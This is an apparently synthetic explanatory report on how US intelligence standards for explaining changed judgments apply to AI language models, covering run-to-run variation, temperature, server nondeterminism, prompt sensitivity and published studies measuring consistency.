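# Run-to-run consistency and the explanation of changed judgments in AI intelligence analysis

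## What the standard asks of an analyst and where AI enters

United States intelligence agencies write assessments for the president, cabinet departments, military commanders and Congress on matters that outsiders cannot observe directly, such as whether a government is building a weapon, where a disease came from, or how long a ceasefire will hold. The agencies return to the same questions for years. A reader who has acted on one assessment needs to know whether the next one reaches the same judgment and, if not, why the analysts changed it.

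The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The seventh of the directive's nine "analytic tradecraft standards", the change standard, requires analysts to explain why their judgments have changed or stayed the same. ODNI wrote it with human authors in mind. The agencies are now introducing language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate new text. A language model can give different judgments on different days from the same documents, and the change standard has no category for this kind of change.

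### The rule and its exceptions

ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines a judgment as a conclusion based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. Under the directive, analysts should tell the reader whether their major judgments on a topic agree with previously published analysis, depart from it, or are initial coverage of a new topic. The explanation can be short, but it should avoid boilerplate and make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgments.

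An analyst has to compare her judgments only with published analysis, so she does not have to explain to the reader how her view changed between drafts. The directive also leaves her to decide which judgments are major, how far back to look and when two products concern the same topic.

Recurrent products, such as a daily crisis report, follow a lighter rule. Analysts should note any change in judgment but need not confirm that a judgment is unchanged. This avoids tedious repetition, but a reader of the daily report will take silence to mean that the judgment stands, when it may only mean that nobody compared today's judgment with last week's. The standard also covers differences between agencies. If two agencies' judgments differ significantly, analysts should consider the difference fully and bring it to the attention of customers, the directive's word for the officials who read intelligence.

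The warning against boilerplate addresses a real habit. A practitioner's guide by pangearesearch, in *ATS 7*, describes an analyst who rates a criminal organisation a moderate risk in January. Over the following months the group changes leaders, police pressure shifts and a new alliance forms. No single event seems large enough to force a revision, so the analyst still writes "moderate" in June, although the overall situation has changed a great deal. The guide also cites a Defense Intelligence Agency warning against overusing "continues" and "remains". An analyst can write that a threat "remains elevated" in March and again in June without checking whether it has grown in between. More concrete CIA advice from 1995, also cited in the guide, was that analysts should use a textbox to explain a major shift from earlier assessments.

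### Seven probability bands

How finely an analyst expresses likelihood partly determines whether a reader can see a change. The directive ties the permitted words to seven probability bands and provides two sets of terms, which analysts should preferably not mix.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
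| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands differ in width, which matters for detecting changes automatically. A probability can rise from 56 to 79 percent and remain "likely", while a move from 54 to 56 percent, which may mean nothing, changes "roughly even chance" to "likely". Neighbouring bands also share their end points, so exactly 20 percent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The directive sets no minimum movement that counts as a change.

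Likelihood describes the event, whereas confidence describes how solid the analyst thinks the basis of a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Either can change without the other. New reporting may raise the analyst's confidence from low to moderate, for example, while the event stays at "likely". Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

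### The pull of the earlier judgment

The change standard is in tension with the directive's standard of objectivity. Under the objectivity standard, analysts must watch for the influence of existing positions and should not be "unduly constrained by previous judgments" when new developments call for a modification. But to comply with the change standard, an analyst has to read the earlier product's conclusion and word her own in relation to it, which is likely to anchor her to the earlier judgment.

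The effort of complying also favours leaving a judgment unchanged. A changed judgment needs a reason that editors and readers will examine, while an unchanged one needs only a sentence or, in a recurrent product, nothing. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) underlies much of the training in this field, described how readily people absorb information that fits what they already think and explain away what does not. Pangearesearch summarises his remedies as writing down in advance what would change one's mind and periodically re-examining important problems from the ground up.

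A recent dispute involves an accusation of this failure. By June 2026 ODNI had rescinded two assessments of "Havana Syndrome", the unexplained illness among American spies and diplomats abroad. Ingber reported in *Tulsi Gabbard rescinds the intelligence community's AHI assessments* that the withdrawn assessments had essentially found it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. According to KEYT, ODNI charged in a memo that the assessments had left out relevant intelligence and had limited collection in order "to maintain an analytic line". The allegation comes from the office of a director who had made the issue a priority. If it is true, the earlier judgment had come to determine which evidence the agencies looked for.

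The two standards are compatible in principle. Objectivity governs how the analyst reaches a judgment, and the change standard governs what she tells the reader afterwards, so she can form her view before opening the old product. But she probably remembers the old product, and may have written it. This order is easier to enforce with a language model, which can be run without the earlier judgment in its input. The section on recording the earlier judgment covers designs for this.

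The objectivity standard lets analysts depart from old judgments when there are "new developments". The change standard also allows for different reasoning, which doesn't require anything new to have happened in the world. An analyst who reconsiders an old argument and decides it was poor therefore has clear support only in the change standard.

### From the Iraq estimate to the present text

The standards grew out of an intelligence failure. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council, which produces estimates for the intelligence agencies collectively, completed *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported a fault it called "layering," in which analysts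 had built new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the doubts attached to them. Because each product was consistent with the last, the conclusion looked better supported than it was.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. According to ODNI, the act required the office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, free of political considerations, based on all available sources and in line with proper tradecraft. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, also connects the common standards to the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq assessment. It argues that tradecraft has since come to be at risk of becoming a "performative" exercise. A sentence about consistency with earlier reporting, included only as a formality, would be a fair example.

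The first version of the directive is dated 21 June 2007, according to *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists. Its clause on change called for analysis that stayed consistent over time or that highlighted any change and gave the rationale. This treated change as the exception. The revision that James Clapper signed on 2 January 2015 treats consistency and change more evenly, since analysts must now account for either. The change standard is worded the same in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* as Clapper signed it and in the amended text.

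ODNI has amended the directive at least twice since then, but neither amendment affects the change standard. One concerns the ombuds, an official to whom analysts can take complaints about bias or politicisation. That amendment's signature date reads as 21 January 2022, but the amendment cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022, so it must have been signed after that. The other requires annual training on the standards and has no legible date.

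The public lists show no sign of a 2026 revision to Directive 203. ODNI still listed the directive in July 2026, without a date, under a notice that ODNI's policies were under review for compliance with executive direction. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived version of the same list, has the same notice. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* gives only the date of January 2015, but it also omits the two known amendments, so it is poor evidence that nothing newer exists. Directive 203 does not mention AI, which is the subject of a separate directive, number 505, dated 17 January 2025.

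### Two judgments that changed

The estimate *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* appeared in November 2007, five months after the first directive, and the National Intelligence Council released its key judgments on 3 December. They end with a table comparing the judgments of May 2005 with those of 2007. In 2005 the agencies had assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by the middle of 2007. The agencies wrote that they "continue to assess" judgments that had held, such as the judgment that Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon.

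This is a very good statement of what had changed, but it gives less of the reasoning. The estimate makes one inference openly, which is that a government that stopped its program is less determined to have the weapon than the agencies had believed since 2005. The public text does not explain what persuaded the agencies that the program had stopped. President Bush supplied that reason at a news conference on 4 December, when he recalled that the Director of National Intelligence had come to him in August with new information.

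In a footnote, the council defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization and covert work on uranium conversion and enrichment, and it excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment. The 2005 judgment was about Iran's intentions, while the headline judgment of 2007 was about the status of the activities in that definition. Some of the difference between the two columns therefore comes from the change in question, in addition to whatever the new information contributed.

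The CIA's shift on the origin of COVID-19 is a harder case. In June 2023 ODNI reported that the CIA and one other agency could not determine the origin of the pandemic. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure, while the Department of Energy and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident, though for different reasons. The directive tells analysts to bring this kind of disagreement to their customers. On 25 January 2025, two days after John Ratcliffe became its director, the CIA announced that it now considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one. It had low confidence in this judgment and said that both origins remained plausible.

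The CIA did not say in its public statement whether new information or different reasoning caused the shift. It referred only to "the available body of reporting", a phrase that would fit almost any judgment. The Associated Press and *The New York Times* both reported that the change was not based on new intelligence, and the *Times* added that analysts had looked more closely at conditions in the Wuhan laboratories before the outbreak. Those reports indicate that different reasoning caused the shift, but a reader has to learn this from the press.

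The *Times* also reported that William Burns, Ratcliffe's predecessor, had told the analysts they needed to take a position, whichever it was. If so, the question had changed here as well, because an analyst who must choose can publish a different judgment from one who may answer "undetermined", even if both view the evidence the same way. The analysis dated from before Ratcliffe's arrival, but because the agency gave no reason of its own, it had no answer to the obvious suspicion that the change of director explained the change of view.

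### How a language model produces a judgment

A language model builds its answer piece by piece. The pieces, or tokens, are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the system picks. The system samples, or draws, one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

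Suppose that a model is about to write the word that states its judgment, that it can choose only "likely" or "unlikely", and that at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 60 and 40 percent. Two runs, meaning two complete executions of the system on the same documents and question, will then disagree 48 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the probability of "likely" to about 88 percent, but the runs still disagree about one time in five. Raising it to 2 brings the probabilities closer together, to roughly 55 and 45 percent. At zero, the system always takes the token with the highest score, so in principle every run produces "likely".

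That last setting can mislead, because the near-even split remains but the operator no longer sees it. A system that always prints the same word can still be wrong, and the directive calls for accurate judgments as well as explained ones.

The draw also affects everything after it, because the model computes each later token from text that now contains "unlikely". The justification that follows will therefore tend to support "unlikely". If the model had drawn "likely", it would have written a justification for that instead, probably just as fluent. Many current systems write out long reasoning before they answer. In these systems, the draw that decides the judgment may come hundreds of tokens earlier, when the model chooses which report to discuss first, and it affects the later text in the same way.

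A model does not retain anything from one session to the next. Training sets its internal numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. Within a session, the model works from the instructions, the documents and the exchange so far, but it loses access to that text when the session closes. Products with a "memory" feature store notes elsewhere and insert them into the next session's input. A published judgment such as the Iran estimate may be reflected in the training data, but a classified assessment from last March presumably is not. If nobody supplies the earlier judgment, a model that writes "this is consistent with our previous assessment" is producing a plausible sentence without having compared the two.

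### What the CIA has announced

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) describes it in similar words, but other outlets made stronger claims. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it "fully autonomous". None of the accounts gives the report's subject or makes clear whether it contained judgments in the directive's sense. "Intelligence report" can also mean a write-up of what a source told a case officer, so these accounts don't establish that AI has already issued a finished assessment that had to satisfy the change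 standard.

Ellis described plans to put AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. He said they would not do the analysts' thinking but would, as Defense One quotes him, "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Drafting a key judgment, however, is rather close to doing the analyst's thinking. Because the change standard is one of the tradecraft standards, these tools could both propose a new judgment and check whether the draft properly explains the change from the old one. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

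He also wants several suppliers, so that no single company can constrain the agency's use of AI. The remark followed a dispute with Anthropic, whose tools President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out. Using several suppliers means that the model behind an assessment will sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the assessment's subject. "We have to move fast," Ratcliffe said of the agency's adoption of AI, in remarks reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

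### Why an AI judgment can differ from the last one

The directive lists only two causes of a changed judgment, new information and different reasoning. Suppose an agency's system rated a government as unlikely to close its border in January and likely to in June. The new information could be that troops have moved or that a source has reported an order. The reasoning could differ if the January assessment treated a trade agreement as a strong restraint and the June one treated it as a weak one.

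The question may also have changed. Someone may have typed "restrict" instead of "close", or removed the option of answering "undetermined". Even a rewording that keeps the meaning can change a model's answer, an effect called prompt sensitivity. The system may have changed too, because the vendor replaced the model, an engineer edited the standing instructions, or the search tool now returns different documents from the same archive. Finally, the difference may be due to chance, since answers can vary from run to run even when the system, the prompt and the evidence file (the exact set of documents the system received) are the same.

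Human analysis has rough counterparts to all of these. The Iran estimate and the COVID-19 judgment both seem to involve a changed question. A new analyst taking over a subject is somewhat like a changed system, and people's judgments vary a little from day to day. But one can usually ask a human author what changed her judgment, and she may remember. With a language model, several causes will often act together. After five months there is new reporting, a newer model and inevitably another draw, and the finished text does not show which of them changed the judgment.

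Chance is the most awkward of the five because two runs on identical evidence will usually differ in their justifications as well as their verdicts. An analyst who compares the January and June texts will find different reasoning in them, and can use it to write an explanation that meets the wording of the change standard even though the change came from a random draw.

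## Measuring how much judgments vary between identical runs

Before an agency can tell whether new reporting changed an AI judgment, it needs to know how much the judgment varies when nothing has changed. It can measure this run-to-run variation by running the same system many times with the same prompt and evidence file. Any later change in the judgment has to be distinguishable from that variation.

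### How to run the test

Suppose the question is whether a government will close its border within 90 days. The tester keeps the model version, temperature, standing instructions, question wording and documents, including their order, the same in every run. The version of a commercial model can be hard to keep fixed. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) point out in *CFOs Meet LLMs* that "gpt-5.4" is only an alias and that the vendor can change the model behind it without notice. The tester should therefore finish all the runs within a short period and record the dates.

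Each run should start in a new session with any memory feature off, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Some services also store answers and return them when a prompt is repeated, which would make any system look perfectly consistent.

Every run should produce a numerical probability as well as one of the directive's terms. Suppose that 20 runs have a mean of 56 percent and a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, of 4 points. Thirteen runs give "likely" and seven give "roughly even chance", so the terms differ in 91 (13 × 7) of the 190 possible pairs of runs, or about 48 percent. The tester should report all of these figures, because "56 percent, likely" doesn't show that seven runs reached a different conclusion.

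Reports of run-to-run consistency should include failed runs too. If failures fall mostly on hard questions, leaving them out will make a system look more consistent than it is. Much of the evidence on repetition comes from AI judges, which are language models used to grade text or pick the better of two answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models as judges. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the required output format in both orderings of the answers for only 1,831 of 2,400 pairs.

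Five runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If five runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5 points (a 95 percent interval, assuming a normal distribution). With 20 runs and the same standard deviation, the range narrows to 3.0–5.8 points.

An agency that only wants the system's majority verdict may need fewer runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 29 tasks and took the majority of 50 trials as the reference. On average, 11 trials were enough for a majority vote to match it with 95 percent probability. Close calls can require many more. If a system answers "likely" in 55 percent of its runs, the majority of 11 runs will be "likely" only about 63 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent would take about 270 runs. Reporting the split is more useful for a judgment that close.

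### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Setting the temperature to zero can reduce variation between runs, but some models can't be set that low. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran all their AI judges at zero except GPT-5.6 Luna, which only runs at a temperature of 1.

Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then an older model, compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero and with identical inputs. On average, two runs disagreed 6.4 percent of the time. All the disagreement came from ten of the 50 pairs, on which two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run, but this is less reassuring for an analyst, whose product may depend on a single judgment, than for someone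 ranking models.

The variation begins with rounding. A computer stores these numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds as it goes, so the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up an enormous number of products to score each token, so small differences of this kind can arise at many points.

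In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributed most of the variation to the amount of traffic on the server. They argued that a common explanation for why the order of addition changes was mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a graphics chip's many cores work at once, and the order depends on which core finishes first. An addition that works this way is called an atomic add, and the researchers wrote that a model's calculations usually contain "not a single atomic add" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

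A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. The arithmetic routines divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size, so the same prompt can go through a different order of addition when the server is busy than when it is quiet. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. *Vosti* (2026) adds other causes on the server, which may split a long prompt into pieces, or reuse part of an earlier calculation on one occasion and recompute it on another. A prompt that includes a large evidence file is a likely candidate for splitting.

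These tiny rounding differences usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. If "likely" scores 14.20001 and "unlikely" scores 14.20000, a change in the fifth decimal place can reverse their order, and the system then prints the other word. The model computes the rest of the answer from that new word, just as it would after a random draw. A long answer contains thousands of tokens, so a near tie somewhere is quite probable. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's summary of the Thinking Machines work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

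### The cost of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab also published routines that fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the routines produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an overhead of about 61.5 percent. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 percent.

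Repeatability can also slow down requests from users who didn't ask for it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and throughput (the number of tokens the server produces per second) fell by 56 percent. It proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking and, where necessary, redoing the output only for requests that need repeatability. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so that the ordinary fast routines always receive work of a controlled shape. It reports throughput 15 to 324 percent higher than with routines of the Thinking Machines kind. These comparisons use different models and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the fixes.

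An agency that runs an open model on its own servers could install one of these fixes itself, while an agency that rents a model would depend on the vendor. Regenerating an assessment word for word would help a reviewer, but exact repetition would still hide how close the judgment was.

It is better to keep the random sampling and record the seed, the number that starts each sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* notes that a seed controls only the sampling, so the arithmetic has to be made repeatable separately. An agency that does both could run the analysis with 20 different seeds to measure the spread of judgments, and later reproduce any of those runs exactly.

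### When the system does its own searching

So far, every run has used the same evidence file. But many current systems are agents, which choose what to search for and read. Two runs of an agent can reach different judgments because they found different documents, even if each interpreted its documents sensibly.

A tester can separate the two effects by letting the agent search five times, saving the documents from each search as a separate evidence file, and then running the system ten times on each file with searching disabled. Differences between runs on the same file come from the model, while differences between the files' underlying averages come from the searches. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so if the standard deviation is 3 points within a file and 4 points between files, the total standard deviation is 5 points, because 9 + 16 = 25. In that case, better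 control over the searches would improve consistency more than any of the server fixes.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, measured the total for AuditForecast, an agent that searches the web and builds each forecast in explicit steps. It calculates a base probability, then adjusts the odds for factors the calculation left out. Asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026, it calculated a base probability of 23.6 percent from the share price and its usual volatility. It then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock futures, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly failed to hold above $300, and by 1.12 for Apple's good results, which gave a final forecast of 19 percent.

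The researchers ran the whole process five times on each of 50 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The average standard deviation was 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini, or about 4 percentage points. Two or three of the 50 questions, depending on the model, had a standard deviation of 10 points or more. An agency would want to know which questions those were, and it can't learn that from an average.

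The reasons also varied between runs. The same factor often came up in several runs under different wording. With GPT-5.4, the runs agreed on whether the factor made the event more or less likely for 86 percent of these recurring factors and disagreed for the rest. In a separate analysis of stock questions, Cao and colleagues found that almost 92 percent of forecasts used the same type of formula but took its main input from different data. The agent counted news related to an Iran ceasefire as a factor in only about half of its forecasts for 22 April, although it had often found the news in its searches. These forecasts were for different stocks rather than reruns, but they show that an agent can find a relevant report and still leave it out of its judgment.

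These questions are easier for a forecasting system than most intelligence questions. The study's Polymarket questions were about stocks, cryptocurrency and sports, and all its forecasts were for events due within a week. A formula and a market price keep the forecasts from different runs close together. No formula gives a base rate for whether a government will close its border, and in such cases AuditForecast's instructions are to fall back on a qualitative assessment. The spread on geopolitical questions is therefore likely to be larger than 4 points, but none of the repeated-run figures here measure it. The next section covers a military crisis simulation, which is closer to an analyst's subject matter.

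### What "96 percent" means in the CFO study

Graham and colleagues' results appear even more stable. They asked GPT-5.4 to answer as the chief financial officer of a specific company on a specific date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They repeated this three times for each of 6,075 real survey responses, with identical input and web search available. The average standard deviation across the three answers was 2.22 points, and about 96 percent of the total variance was between survey responses rather than between repeated answers.

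The 96 percent does not mean that the model repeated itself 96 percent of the time. It is a ratio:

$$\text{share between questions} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the standard deviation between questions and $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the standard deviation between repeated answers to one question. The survey covered booms and recessions from 2002 to 2025, so the scores differed widely, which raises the ratio. If an agency instead tracked questions whose probabilities had a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same run-to-run variation of 2.22 points would give a ratio of about 76 percent, although the system would be just as consistent. For an analyst working on one question, the 2.22 points are more useful than the ratio.

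The design probably also made the answers more consistent. When a financial officer had answered earlier surveys, the prompt included up to 12 of those answers and the model's earlier forecasts for that person. The instructions told the model to treat the person's past answers as "a strong prior". An intelligence system that has last quarter's assessment in its input could look stable for the same reason.

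### The same spread near a band boundary

Whether a few points of variation change the published judgment depends mainly on how close the average is to the cut-off between verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested several judges, including Jev, a model that gives probabilities without writing any text. On yes-or-no questions, they used a cut-off of 0.5 to turn its probability of "yes" into a verdict. With such a cut-off, a shift of three percentage points can reverse the verdict on an item at 0.51 but not on one at 0.80.

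The directive's probability bands have the same effect. Suppose that a system's probabilities follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what AuditForecast showed. At a mean of 53 percent, 2 percent of runs fall below 45, 67 percent fall between 45 and 55, and 31 percent fall above 55. The chance that two runs land in different bands is

$$1 - (0.02^2 + 0.67^2 + 0.31^2) \approx 0.46$$

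So almost half of all pairs of runs would use different words. At a mean of 65 percent, with the same variation, only about 1 percent of pairs would. The table's last column shows the result if the agency publishes the average of four runs, which halves the standard deviation to 2 points.

| Mean probability | Single runs in different bands | Four-run averages in different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 2% |
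| 53% | 46% | 27% |
| 55% | 51% | 50% |
| 60% | 19% | 1% |
| 65% | 1% | less than 0.1% |

"Roughly even chance" is only 10 points wide, so single runs can produce different words even when the mean probability is in the exact middle of the band. Averaging several runs fixes this, but it helps very little when the mean is 55 percent, because the true value is then on the boundary between two bands and more runs can't determine which word is right. A system that rounds to the nearest five points will often print exactly 55, which belongs to both bands, so the agency needs a rule for that number before it starts testing. It could also print the probability next to the word so that the reader can see how far the judgment moved.

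### Conclusions hold steadier than explanations

The change standard requires reasons as well as conclusions, and the reasons may vary more. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had DeepSeek answer 44 questions about one published paper eight times, each time in a new session. They scored how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Similarity averaged 0.750 for descriptive questions, such as what data the researchers used, and 0.551 for explanatory questions, such as why they chose those data.

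This result comes from one model and one source paper, and the score measures only whether two texts cover similar topics. Two answers could give the same reason in different words and score badly. Still, the drop makes sense, because a descriptive answer can usually point to a passage in the paper, whereas the model often has to construct a reason. Siebers and Frantz suggest that a person should check the source when the explanation keeps changing, because the source may be vague or not address the point. An intelligence agency could similarly treat unstable explanations as a sign that the evidence file doesn't contain the reason.

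### How much human experts vary

Expecting AI systems to repeat their judgments perfectly would be unfair if human analysts fall well short of that standard. How much human experts disagree with each other depends heavily on the task. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), three experts compared the outputs of software-evaluation systems and agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.923 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Opus 4.5 did the same kind of task in three separate runs. Any two of its runs agreed 84.2 percent of the time, and all three agreed 76.3 percent of the time. On this evidence, the experts agreed with each other more than the model agreed with itself, but they may have had easier comparisons, since they preferred the same system in almost 80 percent of them.

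Human raters did much worse on the material that Rao and Callison-Burch collected, which included student essays and chatbot conversations. Across six sets of ratings, an individual rater's score matched the rounded average of the others 51 to 73 percent of the time.

In the CFO survey, executives' answers in the same quarter had a standard deviation of 16.5 points. This figure is not comparable to the model's 2.22, because the executives ran different companies and had private information about them, while the model gave its three answers for the same company with the same prompt. When the model played different executives in the same quarter, its answers differed by 12.3 points.

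The closest human equivalent of a rerun would be to give an analyst the same evidence file twice, several months apart, and see whether she reached the same judgment. None of these studies reports such a test. It would be hard to run, because an analyst may recognise the file and remember her answer, while a model in a new session does not. Measuring disagreement between analysts is a poor substitute, since each could reach the same judgment every time and still disagree with the others.

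### A stable system can still be wrong

Repeated runs reveal random errors but not errors that recur every time. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave three models 993 exam questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects. They ran each model five times with each of three prompts. Accuracy hardly varied between runs, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.58 percentage points. If each answer had independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, the standard deviation would have been about 0.95 points, so the models must have been missing many of the same questions each time.

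One of those questions was whether the product owner is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. All three models answered yes. The official guide gives the responsibility to the whole team, but Vilar and colleagues suggest that the models learned otherwise from years of online discussion. Telling the models to justify their answers from the guide did not correct the mistake. An intelligence system could fail in the same way if common opinion in its training data outweighed a report in the evidence file, and 20 reruns would all return the same wrong answer.

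Consistency can also come from an arbitrary habit. *Will the Judge Flip?* tested four models twice on the same 100 pairs of answers, and none changed a verdict. Swapping the order of the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the model. Cao and colleagues found another habit when they asked an agent to list evidence and weigh it without a prescribed method. Whatever the question, the agent almost always started at 50 percent and added or subtracted from there. That fixed starting point would help keep runs close together, but nothing about the question justified it, and the forecasts were less accurate than AuditForecast's.

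A second opinion from a different model is a weaker check than it seems, because models can share the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on Jev's most confident errors, 96 percent of the other AI judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50 percent if the judges had erred independently. An agency therefore has to test accuracy separately, on questions whose answers it already knows.

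## Testing the effect of wording, language and model version

Repeated identical runs show only how much a judgment varies by chance. New wording, a different document order or a replacement model can change the judgment by more than that, and an agency can measure each effect by making the change deliberately.

### Building the test

For the border question, the tester might write ten versions of the same tasking. In one version, the tester should ask how likely the border is to stay open, then subtract the answer from 100. Someone who knows the subject should check that no version changes the question. The tester then runs each version ten times with the same model and evidence file.

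Suppose the answers to any one version have a standard deviation of 4 points. The averages of ten answers would then differ by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points (4 divided by the square root of 10). If the ten averages actually have a standard deviation of 6 points, the part due to wording is

$$\sigma_{\text{wording}} = \sqrt{6^2 - \frac{4^2}{10}} \approx 5.9$$

In this example, the wording of the question affects the judgment more than random variation between runs does. The tester can repeat the exercise with the documents shuffled, and again with the question in another language, making one change at a time.

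In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) made seven kinds of change to questions for four families of models at temperature zero. They measured consistency as the share of versions that produced the most common answer. It averaged 0.94 when they swapped in synonyms and 0.91 when they paraphrased the instruction, but only 0.41 when they reordered the answer options. Answers to questions about opinions and values were also less stable than answers to factual ones. A system that picks its term from a list of the directive's seven bands is answering a multiple-choice question, so the tester should shuffle that list too.

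Testing a system with ten versions of an instruction that differ only in their synonyms would make it look more consistent than it is. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words with synonyms changed a model's classifications by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Rearranging the instruction's clauses gave results that differed from those of the other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that a model's probabilities were largely stable under ordinary paraphrase but less so when the evidence came before the definitions of the possible answers.

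### A military crisis simulation from 2024

The best-known study of this problem in a security setting is *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), which tested five models that vendors have since replaced. In a wargame about a confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, each model had to recommend a course of action to the US president. The models answered in their own words, whereas earlier wargame studies had made them choose from a fixed list of actions.

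Free-form answers are harder to compare, because two texts can recommend the same thing in different words. The researchers used BERTScore, which relies on a smaller language model to turn each token into a list of numbers (a vector) representing its meaning in context. For every token in one text, BERTScore finds the token in the other text with the most similar vector. If the first text has $m$ tokens with vectors $x_i$ and the second has $n$ tokens with vectors $y_j$, then

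$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The researchers rescaled $F$ to run from roughly 0 to 1 and subtracted it from 1 to get an inconsistency score. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.

The researchers tested the score on texts they had altered in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, restructuring sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the form gave 0.37. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. In both, GPT-4 proposed talks through the United Nations, but in one it recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops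 for now, while in the other it requested $200 million to speed up automated defences for the naval task force.

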